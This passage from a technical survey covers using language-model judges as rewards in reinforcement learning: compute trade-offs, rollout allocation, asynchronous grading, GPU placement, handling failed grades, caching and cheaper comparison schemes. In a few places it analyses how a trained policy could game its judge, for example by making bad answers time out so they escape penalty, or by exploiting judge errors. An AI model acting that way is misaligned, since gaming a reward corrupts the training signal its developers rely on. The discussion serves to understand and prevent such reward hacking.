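| Scalar model, scoring whole answers | 27 billion | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Scorer of individual steps, no reasoning | 72 billion | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning judge, whole answers | 32 billion | 51.1 | not tested |
| Reasoning judge, whole answers and steps | 32 billion | 52.0 | not tested |

A single answer without selection scored 38.2. The best reasoning judge did better choosing among 8 answers than any of the other scorers did choosing among 64. The paper's headline margin is 4.30 to 6.63 percentage points, but the margin over the strongest competitor in the table is only 1.4. Most of the benefit came from one reasoning call per answer. Checking the steps as well added 0.9 points and needed about ten more calls per answer, since answers had about ten steps on average.

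With a poor judge, sampling more answers can make the result worse. With one eight-billion-parameter scorer, the result fell from 40.2 with two answers to 35.5 with 64, below the score for a single unselected answer. Overoptimization can occur here without any training because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad answer that the scorer rates highly.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, reached a less favourable result for judging. They compared it with majority voting, in which the system generates many solutions and returns the most common final answer, with no judge involved. The same eight-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions and, after fine-tuning, verified them. They measured compute as

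compute = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of verifications per solution, and λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. For this model λ was 2, so a solution with 32 verifications took as much compute as 65 solutions without any.

Singhi and colleagues found that judging matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they also counted verification, judging needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. Judging helped more on harder problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%.

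The two papers compare reasoning judges with different alternatives, so they disagree less than they seem to. Majority voting works well when many solutions can arrive at the same number, but open-ended responses such as condolence letters rarely match, so tasks without an automatic check usually need some kind of judge. For these tasks, the comparison with non-reasoning scorers is more relevant.

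Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications. In the formula for training, the number of votes stays fixed. The two probably differ because selection depends on the single highest score, and each added candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to score high by luck. Training averages over all the rollouts, so one lucky score matters less as the number of rollouts rises.

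A brief search found no reinforcement learning experiment from 2026 that varied both the number of votes and the group size at equal total compute. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest. It chooses the group size that minimises the error in the gradient for a fixed number of answers, but it doesn't vary the number of votes.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) varied the number of rollouts in training with a rubric judge, without holding compute fixed. On one task, performance rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 by 32 rollouts and changed little after that. According to the paper, the judge's capacity also limits how many rollouts are practical, especially when it checks several criteria in parallel. Once performance levels off, a developer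 loses little by moving some of the budget from rollouts to judging.

### Which prompts deserve rollouts

So far every prompt has received the same number of rollouts. Several recent methods instead give fewer rollouts to prompts whose groups end in ties.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, VIP, predicts the policy's success rate on each prompt before sampling, using a statistical model that draws on recent results for that prompt and for prompts with similar content. For pass-or-fail rewards, the gradient variance is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the success rate, so it is largest for prompts the policy solves half the time. VIP then divides a fixed number of rollouts among the prompts to minimise the total gradient variance. If the baseline for each answer leaves out that answer's own score, and we ignore upper and lower limits on rollouts per prompt, the number of rollouts a prompt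 gets beyond its first is proportional to √(q(1 − q)). A prompt with a 50% success rate gets about 2.3 times as many additional rollouts as one with a 95% success rate.

With an average of eight rollouts per prompt, VIP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 3.4% to 9.7%. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller, and a few results got worse.

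DUET, the method from Hu and colleagues, also accounts for the length of the answers. It makes the number of rollouts for a prompt proportional to

σ / √(cost per rollout)

where σ measures how much the gradient contributions of that prompt's rollouts have varied in recent steps. DUET also stops a rollout shortly after a final answer appears, and cuts off most of those that run unusually long without one. With half the rollout budget, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 56.8 for ordinary GRPO with the full budget, and training ran 2.51 times as fast. Early stopping contributes to this result, so the allocation rule can't take all the credit.

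Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, instead decide which prompts to keep during sampling. Their method, SARA, generates a few rollouts for a prompt and checks them. If at least one is right and one is wrong, it keeps the prompt. If all the results are the same, it estimates the chance that a full group would be mixed, and once that chance is too low, it abandons the prompt and uses the freed budget for new ones.

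In this small preprint, which used a single GPU, SARA needed 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, a method that generates full groups and throws away the tied ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SARA averaged 53.3 on five benchmarks with 490,000 rollouts, while a method that predicted difficulty beforehand averaged 53.1 with 150,000. Combining the two gave the best result, 54.9, with 210,000 rollouts.

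All three methods assume that checking an answer takes almost no compute. Hu and colleagues say that verifiers and reward models take significantly less compute than generation. Nguyen and colleagues list running times for sampling and updating but not for scoring, and they leave noisy rewards to future work. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a more recent method of the same kind, which also uses rewards that mark an answer as exactly right or wrong.

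A judge that uses a lot of compute changes how DUET's rule allocates rollouts, because each rollout then takes p + Kj compute. Suppose answers to one prompt take 200 tokens, answers to another take 3,200, and both prompts are equally informative. If only sampling is counted, the first prompt should get four times as many rollouts as the second. If judging adds the equivalent of 1,000 tokens to every answer, it should get only 1.9 times as many. Avoiding a useless rollout also saves more compute, because it avoids the judge calls as well. This favours predicting which prompts are useful before sampling, provided the predictions are good.

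SARA would also lose time, because it needs verdicts before it can choose the next rollouts. Most groups take two to four rounds, and with a reasoning judge SARA would have to wait for the slowest verdict in each round.

Judge noise is a more serious problem for these methods than the compute and time that judging takes. VIP and DUET look for prompts whose rewards vary, and random judge errors also make rewards vary. Without a correction, DUET would send extra rollouts to prompts on which the judge is inconsistent, even if the answers are equally good.

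SARA could select for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of incorrect answers. In a group of eight incorrect answers, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 34%. SARA would treat a group with a wrong pass as mixed and keep it, while abandoning many of the groups the judge graded correctly. If there is exactly one wrong pass, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforces the answer the judge misgraded. A second vote on only the answers that decide whether a group is mixed would catch some of these cases with far fewer calls than voting twice on everything.

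## Running the judge while answers are still being generated

In a synchronous training step, the judge starts only after the policy has finished its last answer, and by then most of the answers have been ready for some time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that about three quarters of its answers had at most 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. With asynchronous grading, a judge could grade the short answers while the policy is still writing the long ones. The judge reads the same text, only earlier, so the step can get shorter without any change in the scores.

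### Grading each answer as it finishes

A step with asynchronous grading runs as follows:

1. The policy starts writing answers to all the prompts.
2. When it finishes an answer, the training system sends that answer to the judge straight away. The policy carries on with the others.
3. The system stores each score until the whole group has one, because GRPO needs the group's mean.
4. When the last score arrives, the system computes the remaining advantages and updates the policy.

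Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the judge takes 15 seconds per answer and can grade only one at a time.

| Answer | Finished after | Graded after, if the judge waits for all four | Graded after, if the judge starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 115 s | 35 s |
| B | 30 s | 130 s | 50 s |
| C | 40 s | 145 s | 65 s |
| D | 100 s | 160 s | 115 s |

The update can start after 115 seconds instead of 160. Three of the four verdicts no longer add waiting time, but the fourth still adds 15 seconds, because the judge can't grade an answer before the policy has finished it.

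If the judge had enough hardware to grade all four answers at the same time, it could wait for D and still finish after 115 seconds, so overlap would save no time. Overlap mainly saves the time answers spend queuing for a busy judge. A developer can use that saving to shorten steps, or keep the same step length and serve the judge on fewer GPUs.

Overlapping judging with generation works best when the judge can grade each answer alone, for example against a rubric written in advance. If the judge compares answers in pairs, it has to wait until both are finished. In a group of 16 answers, 15 of the 120 comparisons involve the answer that finishes last, so the judge can't start those until sampling ends.

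Scoring answers early can also shorten sampling. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, describe ROLL Flash, a training system that sends each finished answer directly to a reward worker. It can discard groups whose scores are all the same and stop sampling once it has enough useful groups. With eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, generation averaged 37 seconds, compared with 125 seconds for a system that scored only complete batches. ROLL Flash also kept up to 16 extra prompts in progress in this test, so early scoring doesn't account for the whole difference.

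### What overlap saved in one training run

Weng and colleagues timed the same training setup with and without overlap, averaging the times over the first 100 steps. Their policy normally wrote 512 answers per step, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

| Reward | Sampling and judging | Rest of the step | Whole step | Increase over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, no judge | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | |
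| Judge starts after sampling | 156 s + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 80% |
| Same judge, overlapped | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43% |
| Faster judge, overlapped | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 8% |

Judging took 247 seconds and sampling took 156. If the two overlapped completely, they would take 247 seconds together, and the rest of the step would add 158 seconds, for a total of 405. The overlapped step actually took 449 seconds, 44 seconds longer than with complete overlap.

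Weng and colleagues don't explain this gap, but much of it probably arises because the judge has to wait for finished answers. To finish in 247 seconds, the judge would need a full load of work from the first second, when no answer is ready. It also has to wait for the longest answers, so the work it couldn't do earlier is left until the end. If sampling took about 156 seconds in the overlapped run too, the judge kept working for another 135 seconds after the policy had finished. The judge may also run less efficiently when answers arrive a few at a time, because fewer requests share each pass through its weights.

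With the faster judge, sampling and judging together took only about 23 seconds longer than sampling alone. That judge could grade answers almost as fast as the policy generated them, and most of the extra time was probably spent grading the last answers.

The fastest judged step took 226 seconds less than the slowest. Overlapping judging with generation saved 114 of those seconds, and switching to a faster judge saved the other 112. Overlap leaves the reward unchanged, but switching judges makes it less accurate. Weng and colleagues' full reward scored 78.1 on the RewardBench v2 benchmark with the faster judge, compared with 85.1 with the slower one.

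The step times also leave out the extra hardware. In their main experiments, Weng and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H800 GPUs for the policy and another 16 for the judge. If the timing runs had the same setup, a step scored by rules reserved 1.4 GPU-hours and a step with the faster judge reserved 3.0, more than twice as much for a step that took only 8% longer. For the slower judge, overlap cut the reserved time from 5.0 to 4.0 GPU-hours per step, but total compute did not fall because the judge still handled the same calls. The judge ran as a shared service, so other runs may have used its GPUs for some of the time they would otherwise have been idle.

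### Where to run the judge

A judge can run on its own GPUs or share the policy's. *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example*, from redai-infra's documentation for the training framework Relax, describes several ways to place a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 30-billion-parameter judge on eight GPUs.

| Layout | While the policy samples | While the policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | The judge has one GPU and the policy samples on three | Two other GPUs train the policy |
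| Time-sharing, split | Four GPUs sample and four judge | All eight train the policy |
| Time-sharing, shared | All eight run both models | All eight train the policy |

In the shared layout, the policy gets 60% of each GPU's memory and the judge gets 30%, with the rest left free for temporary data. Before each update, both time-sharing layouts move the sampling and judging models out of GPU memory to make room for training. redai-infra recommends time-sharing because a dedicated judge GPU sits idle during training. That is a strong argument when sampling stops for each update, but a weaker one when the policy keeps generating during the update, because a dedicated judge then still has answers to grade.

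A GPU reserved for the judge can be underused even while answers are coming in. Gao and colleagues write that training systems often reserve a fixed share of their GPUs for the judge, for example a quarter. In their measurements, a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its compute units on average, because the judge usually had few answers to grade at a time. Asynchronous grading tends to make this worse because it sends answers to the judge one by one instead of in a large batch.

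However, a developer can't reclaim all of the other 77%. Generating text depends on memory speed, so some compute units would stay idle even under a heavier load. The GPUs that ran the policy peaked at about 80% utilization.

RollPacker, a system built by Gao and colleagues, runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs at the same time. The two models have to share compute units, so RollPacker uses Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets two programs run on one GPU at once. They also have to share memory, most of which the policy already needs for its weights and KV cache. RollPacker therefore keeps most of the judge's layers in the host computer's memory and copies each one to the GPU while the GPU computes the layer before it.

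With MPS, training steps ran up to 1.25 times as fast as when both models shared the same GPUs without it. Copying layers during computation made the judge up to 1.4 times as fast as alternating between copying and computing. Both results compare two versions of co-location, so they don't show how its speed compares with that of reserved GPUs. A crash in the judge could also interrupt the policy, because MPS doesn't guarantee fault isolation between programs.

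Keeping layers in host memory seems a poor fit for a judge that reasons at length, because the GPU must fetch the missing layers again for every token it generates. Keeping half of a 7-billion-parameter model there means transferring about 7 gigabytes per token. A fast PCIe 5.0 connection carries at most 64 gigabytes per second, so each token would take at least 0.11 seconds. The 982 tokens of a typical high-effort verdict would take nearly two minutes, although the judge could generate several verdicts at once in that time. The scheme suits a judge that processes a long answer and outputs a few words.

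Overlapping the scoring with sampling brought larger gains. On a mix of mathematics, code and judged questions, it made RollPacker 1.48 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter policy, 1.35 times for 14 billion and 1.18 times for 32 billion. The larger policies were also allowed longer answers, so sampling took up a larger share of each training step and overlapping the scoring saved relatively less time.

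These gains depend on another feature of RollPacker. In most steps, it starts 25% more prompts than it needs and keeps the ones that finish first, then returns to the slow prompts in occasional long steps. This makes sampling much shorter, so scoring takes up a larger share of the step. In an ordinary run with the 7-billion-parameter judge, scoring took 7% of the time, so even perfect overlap would have saved at most that much. In Weng and colleagues' synchronous run, scoring's share was 44%.

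### Judging an agent while it works

With agents, judging can begin before a rollout is complete. Wan and colleagues' judge for computer-use agents describes a trajectory by making two calls for each step, neither of which depends on later steps. The judge can therefore make these calls while the computer carries out the agent's next actions, when the agent's GPUs would otherwise be idle. Only the final search for evidence has to wait until the trajectory is complete.

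The training code sends each screenshot and action to the judge's server as soon as it is produced, and the server puts them in order. Wan and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of tasks, once with judging after each trajectory and once with judging while the trajectory was still being generated. The table gives the average time per round of interaction. Waiting time includes all overhead beyond the work of the agent and the computer.

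| Tasks | Round, judging afterwards | Of which waiting | Round, overlapped | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 61.0 s | 24.1 s | 46.6 s | 8.1 s |
| Impress presentations | 55.3 s | 20.6 s | 48.0 s | 9.4 s |
| Operating system | 59.2 s | 10.2 s | 51.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Average | 58.5 s | 18.3 s | 48.8 s | 7.9 s |

Overlap cut the average waiting time by 57% and the whole round by 17%. The round doesn't always shorten by as many seconds as the waiting does. For Impress, waiting fell by 11.2 seconds but the round shortened by only 7.3 seconds, so the agent and computer must have taken longer. The judge's calls may have slowed the agent down, or the two training runs may have differed.

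A judge of written answers can do less of its work in advance. It can process the prompt and rubric early, but an answer that starts well may still end badly, so the judge has to wait for the complete text before doing most of its reasoning.

Because the early calls use the same screenshots as before, overlap shouldn't make the reward easier to exploit, but it doesn't remove the judge's existing errors. Over 75 training steps with one model, the share of trajectories that the judge passed rose by 13.7 percentage points, but the share that passed the benchmark's own rules rose by only 9.5.

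### Updating without the late answers

With asynchronous grading, each policy update still has to wait for every score. Fully asynchronous training removes this wait by having some GPUs generate answers continuously while others train on whichever answers have been scored. An answer that finishes late goes into a later update, and its staleness is the number of policy updates since its generation began.

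The judge's score for a stale answer is just as accurate as before, because the text hasn't changed. But the current policy might be more or less likely to write that answer than the older policy that generated it. Several training algorithms correct for this by weighting answers, so that an answer the current policy is half as likely to write counts half as much. They also cap the weights so that a few answers can't dominate the update.

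ROLL Flash, a system by Lu and colleagues, limits staleness with a setting called the asynchronous ratio, α. When α is 2, the system never trains on an answer that the policy began generating more than two versions ago. It enforces this limit by holding at most 1 + α batches of answers at a time, so it doesn't have to discard any for being too old. AReaL, an earlier system, controls the average staleness of a batch instead, which can let through a few much older answers.

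Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per step. If training uses each answer once and the developer divides the GPUs well between generation and training, the bounds are:

synchronous step ≤ (N/K)(g + u) + L

asynchronous step ≤ (N/K)(g + u) + L/(α + 1)

Here N is the number of answers per step, K is the number of GPU workers, g and u are the average times to generate and train on an answer, and L is the time for the longest answer. Staleness only reduces the last term. If the first term is 200 seconds and L is 150 seconds, the bound is 350 seconds for a synchronous step, 275 with α at 1, 250 with α at 2 and 217 with α at 8. Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two versions of staleness.

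In their measurements, with 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained 28% faster than in the synchronous setup when α was 1 and 64% faster when α was 2. Higher values gave no further gain.

Lu and colleagues also measured accuracy with α set to 2 and to 8, using ordinary GRPO and several algorithms designed for stale data. All of them reached about the same accuracy as synchronous training, slightly higher on two mathematics benchmarks and slightly lower on a third. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, write that asynchronous training often makes models less accurate and less stable. The two papers share several authors, but only Lu and colleagues ran the comparison, so their result is stronger evidence for the tasks they tested.

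Those tasks were mathematics problems. A reasoning judge makes staleness harder to control because an answer continues to age while it waits for its score. If the policy updates every 100 seconds and a verdict takes 150 seconds, one or two updates happen during the wait, which is at least half of an allowance of two updates. Long answers become the most stale because they take longer to write and usually longer to judge. Staleness also delays any warning that the policy has started to exploit the judge, since the latest scored answers come from an older version of the policy.

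### When a grade never arrives

A judge call may fail because the server crashes or the judge reaches its length limit before it gives a verdict. A developer can also set a time limit so that the slowest verdicts don't hold up the whole step, but the training system then needs a rule for what reward an ungraded answer gets.

Relax gives a score of 1 only if the judge's output is exactly "1". Anything else gets 0, including "1." with a full stop, "Yes", or text on several lines. If a reasoning judge's output included its reasoning, every answer would get 0, so the answers in every group would tie and the policy would learn nothing. A developer would soon notice that, but an occasional stray full stop is harder to spot.

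Giving an ungraded answer the lowest score can do more damage than it seems. In the earlier rental-deposit example, four answers scored 8, 6, 5 and 1. The table shows their advantages if the judge call for the best answer fails, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answer | All four graded | A fails and gets 0 | A fails and is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | none |
| B | +1 | +3 | +2 |
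| C | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| D | −4 | −2 | −3 |

With a default of 0, training discourages the best answer most and gives substantial credit to an average one. If A is left out, the policy learns nothing from it, but the other three answers stay in the right order.

If failures are random, their effects average out over many steps. The bigger danger is that some kinds of answers cause more failures than others. An answer's average reward is

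average reward = (1 − f) r + f d

where f is the chance that grading fails, r is the score the answer gets when grading works, and d is the default. Suppose a long, careful answer deserves an 8 but the judge times out on it 20% of the time. With a default of 0 it averages 6.4, less than a simpler answer that always gets a 7. The policy would learn to write answers that are easy to judge, even though the judge itself prefers the careful one.

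A generous default creates the opposite incentive, to make bad answers hard to grade. If ungraded answers get a 5, a policy that would otherwise earn a 1 gains four points by making the judge run out of time. Leaving out ungraded answers weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because bad answers that the judge can't grade avoid the penalty that makes other bad answers less likely.

Code tests raise a similar problem. RollPacker gives a reward of 0 to programs that run too long, and it sets the time limit for each test from the programs that have passed so far:

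time limit = 1.5 × the longest time of any correct program, but at least 2 and at most 30 seconds

On code tasks, this made sampling and scoring together 1.6 times as fast on average as they were with a fixed 30-second limit. But a correct program that exceeds the limit counts as wrong, so it never raises the limit for the next program. If the first correct programs are all fast, the policy can't get credit for a much slower correct solution. That may be acceptable for code, where speed is often part of the task, but it is harder to justify for a judge, because a verdict may be slow for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer.

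RollPacker can also discard slow answers before scoring. In its short steps, it starts ten answers to a prompt and keeps the first eight to finish. When a prompt finishes in time, its two slowest answers don't come back, which tilts the data towards short answers. Gao and colleagues argue that their method only changes the order of the training data, since slow prompts return later, but this is true only of whole prompts. Validation scores still stayed close to those of ordinary training.

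Neither Gao and colleagues nor redai-infra reports whether a policy learned to avoid or cause missing grades. Weng and colleagues treat the programs in their reward differently depending on when they fail. They discard any program that can't run before training starts, and if a prompt has no working programs left, they shift the programs' weight to the other parts of the reward. A program that keeps failing during training counts as a failed check.

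A similar fallback for a judge would be to retry a failed call with a lower reasoning setting and leave the answer out if that fails too. The retry adds to the wait if it comes at the end of a step, and its score may be less accurate, but this approach is less likely to penalize a good answer for being hard to grade. Recording the failure rate by answer length also helps. If calls fail more often on long answers and the policy's answers are getting shorter, the time limit may be the cause.

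## Making fewer judge calls

Running the judge during sampling shortens the wait, but the judge still does the same work. A developer can reduce that work by reusing earlier results, putting several questions into one call, comparing fewer pairs of answers, or dropping prompts whose groups end in ties.

### Three kinds of caching

Caching means storing a result so that the system doesn't have to compute it again. A judging system can cache the processed text of a prompt, a rubric or a score.

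A judge that grades eight answers to one prompt processes the same instructions, rubric and prompt eight times. Prefix caching avoids this by storing the server's intermediate results for the shared text and reusing them. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* page, vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, splits text into blocks and gives each block a label computed from its tokens and the previous block's label. Two requests can share a block only if everything before it also matches, so the shared text has to come first. If the answer comes before the rubric, the server has to process the rubric again for every answer.

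The table applies this to the earlier example run, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. It assumes the 1,000 input tokens consist of 300 tokens of instructions, a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

| Tokens per step | Without prefix caching | With prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions | 307,200 | 300 |
| Reading prompts | 204,800 | 25,600 |
| Reading answers | 512,000 | 512,000 |
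| Writing verdicts, low effort | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Writing verdicts, high effort | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |

Caching cuts the number of tokens the judge reads by 47% but doesn't change the number it writes. vLLM's *automatic prefix caching* guide warns that caching doesn't help when the server spends most of its time generating text. For a single request, caching saves about 0.05 seconds, a tenth of the time a low-effort verdict takes but less than 1% of the time for a high-effort one. In a batch of 64, decoding takes far less GPU time per verdict, so caching saves about a fifth of the GPU time even at high effort. Caching saves more when prompts share a long text. A 10,000-token reference document would add 10.2 million tokens to read per step without caching and 1.3 million with it.

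Storing rubrics for reuse means fewer have to be written. RM-R1, the judge described earlier, writes a new rubric each time it judges a chat prompt. Weng and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write one rubric per prompt before training. Their runs scored about 410,000 answers to 13,000 prompts, so each rubric was used for about 32 answers. Reusing rubrics doesn't reduce the number of judge calls, and Weng and colleagues made more calls because their judge checked each criterion separately.

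The short programs they prepared at the same time do replace calls. They extracted 8,887 requirements that code can check from about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, or about 1.8 per prompt. For a group of 16 answers, the programs therefore replace about 28 calls to a judge that would otherwise check each requirement separately.

Writing the rubrics can take a lot of compute. For 1,865 evaluation prompts, Weng and colleagues needed about 6 hours on 16 H800 GPUs with the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but only about 10 minutes with GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. They caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the hardware behind the API is unknown. At the open model's rate, rubrics for all 13,000 training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as the policy itself used in their smallest policy run. But a developer can reuse the rubrics in later runs. Using the open model's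 rubrics instead of GPT-5's lowered the full reward's score on RewardBench v2 only from 85.1 to 84.5.

Storing scores lets training skip an entire judge call only when the policy writes exactly the same answer again. If each token in a 500-token answer had a 90% chance of coming out the same, the chance of repeating the whole answer would be about 1 in 10²³. Stored scores therefore seldom help with freshly sampled letters or summaries.

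Stored scores help when answers are short or the judge sees only a small part of each one. If a policy writes 1,024 solutions to a mathematics problem but they contain only 40 different final answers, a judge that checks just the final answer needs 40 calls. Stored scores also help when a developer restarts a crashed step or trains on old answers again.

### All the criteria in one call

If the judge checks all of a rubric's criteria in one call, the example run needs 1,024 calls per step instead of 7,680. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for this that numbers the criteria and requires an explanation and a true-or-false verdict on each.

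Grading a whole rubric in one call reduces compute by much less than it reduces the number of calls, because the judge still has to explain every verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models with a separate call for each criterion and with one call for the whole rubric, using 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. For GPT-5.6 Luna, separate calls cost 2.36 times as much as whole-rubric calls without prompt caching, and 1.82 times as much with it.

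Fewer calls can also mean a longer wait. Suppose the judge writes 130 tokens about each of 7.5 criteria. A single call covering all the criteria would take about 8 seconds on the A100 in the earlier example, because the judge writes the explanations in sequence. Separate calls could run in parallel and finish in a little over one second if enough GPUs were free.

The usual argument for separate calls is accuracy. When a judge checks several criteria in one call, a good impression on one may influence its other verdicts, as happens with human raters. But Rao and Callison-Burch found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between separate and combined calls in only 2 of 27 comparisons. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found small and mixed changes when a judge checked several criteria at once in deep research, where an agent searches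 for sources and writes a long report.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies on such reports, with a 72-billion-parameter judge and five to seven criteria per prompt. Two of the GRPO policies differed in how the judge scored reports during training. After the first pass through the training data, the policy trained with a separate score for each criterion scored 42.8 on Deep Research Bench, and the policy trained with one overall score based on all the criteria scored 38.6. When a different model evaluated the same policies, the order reversed, with 24.2 for separate scores and 30.5 for one overall score. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls, since a single call could have returned a score for each criterion.

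### Cheaper ways to compare answers

Comparing every pair in a group of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 28 for a group of eight. That is 3.5 times as many as scoring each answer once, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, perhaps because the judge has to read two answers per comparison and may need more reasoning. At that rate, their 120-hour run would have taken a month with comparisons, and they didn't attempt larger experiments with them.

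Several schemes need fewer comparisons.

| Scheme | What the judge compares | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every answer with every other | 28 | 120 |
| Circle | Each answer with the next, and the last with the first | 8 | 16 |
| One reference | One answer in the group with each of the others | 7 | 15 |
| Knockout | Pairs of answers, with losers dropping out | 7 | 15 |
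| Seeded knockout | One reference with each of the others, then a knockout | 14 | 30 |
| Three opponents | Each new answer with the best, worst and median so far | 18 | 42 |
| Three knockouts | Three knockouts with different random draws | 21 | 45 |

A cheaper model can also settle the easy pairs and leave only the close ones to the judge.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes comparing answers in a circle, each with the next and the last with the first. With 16 answers per prompt, this cut the number of comparisons from 120 to 16. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, which helps balance any preference for a position without extra calls. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 5, and an answer's reward is the average of its two scores. If the two answers in a pair get the same score, a separate ranking breaks the tie.

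Those scores matter because wins and losses alone would make the circle very noisy. Even with a perfect judge, the fourth-best of eight answers placed in random order would beat both neighbours 29% of the time and lose to both 14% of the time. Nvidia's description of the method reports no test against comparing all pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which follows a similar recipe, compares all pairs to get high-quality training signals.

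With one reference answer, the result depends on which answer the system picks. If the judge reports only wins and losses, the other seven answers tie whenever the reference is the best or worst of eight, which happens a quarter of the time. BRPO samples its reference answer this way. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that nobody has explicitly quantified how much performance BRPO's approximation might lose.

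A knockout finds the best answer if the judge makes no mistakes, but it ranks the others poorly. In a random draw of eight, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and tying with the worst. *ArenaRL* (2026) addresses this by first comparing one reference answer with each of the others, then using the results to keep the strongest answers apart in the draw. When answers drop out in the same round, their average scores from earlier comparisons break the tie.

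Knockouts also save more compute than time, since each round has to wait for the previous one. If a verdict takes 8 seconds, a knockout of eight answers takes three rounds, or at least 24 seconds. With enough GPUs, the judge could compare all 28 pairs in parallel in 8 seconds.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes the scheme with three opponents, which works well with asynchronous grading. As each answer finishes, the judge compares it with the best, worst and median of the answers that finished earlier. In a group of 16, the last answer needs 3 comparisons instead of 15.

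### Repeated knockouts in training

Yang and colleagues' method, Tournament-GRPO, runs several knockout tournaments on the same eight answers, with a new random draw each time. An answer earns a point for every win, and the method rescales the total points so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The table shows Yang and colleagues' scores on Deep Research Bench. The first row averages five methods that score answers individually.

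| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | 8 or more | 11.5 h | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 | 55.0 |

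Yang and colleagues highlight the version with three knockouts. Compared with all pairs, it used 25% fewer calls, took 23.5% less time, and scored 6 points higher after the first pass but 2.8 points lower after the second.

More knockouts should make the ranking less noisy, but the scores don't rise steadily as knockouts are added. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times and got almost identical scores, but this doesn't show how much scores would vary across training runs.

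The number of calls doesn't explain most of the training time either. Each additional knockout added only 3 to 5 hours, while one knockout took 48 hours longer than single-answer scoring, even though both used about the same number of calls. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the policies trained with comparisons may have written longer reports or searched more. The judge gave its verdicts without written reasoning, and each extra call would take more compute and time with a reasoning judge.

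Another version of Tournament-GRPO needs even fewer calls. The judge reads four answers at a time and picks the best two, so reducing eight answers to two takes three calls. With one tournament per prompt, the policy scored 48.8 after the first pass and 53.1 after the second, both higher than when the judge compared all pairs. Yang and colleagues don't report a separate training time for this version, and the judge has to read four long reports in each call.

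The tournament policies also outscored the all-pairs policy when a different model evaluated them after the first pass, scoring at least 38.6 compared with 35.5. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the tournament policies scored 51.1 to 52.5 and the all-pairs policy scored 51.7.

### Learning from pairs, scoring one answer at a time

Developers often train judges to compare two answers because people's preferences are easier to collect than reliable scores. Song and colleagues' method, IRPM, uses these preferences to train a judge that scores one answer at a time, so a group of eight answers takes 8 calls instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

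For each training pair, the judge grades the two answers separately, several times each, and writes a critique before every score. In one version of IRPM, the reward for each grading of the better answer is the share of the worse answer's scores that it exceeds. For example, if the better answer gets 8, 7 and 5 and the worse one gets 6, 5 and 3, the reward is 1 for the 8 and the 7, and one third for the 5. The reward for a grading of the worse answer is higher when more of the better answer's scores are above it. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded gradings more likely, so the judge learns to give better answers higher scores without seeing two answers together.

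Song and colleagues report that IRPM scored 2.8% higher on average across three benchmarks than the best earlier judges of single answers, and that it came close to leading comparison judges. They also say it trained better policies than comparison judges did, with much less compute. But their training data left out pairs where people only slightly preferred one answer, so the judge may be weaker on close calls, which become more common as a policy improves and its answers become more alike.

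### Whether fewer calls make the reward easier to exploit

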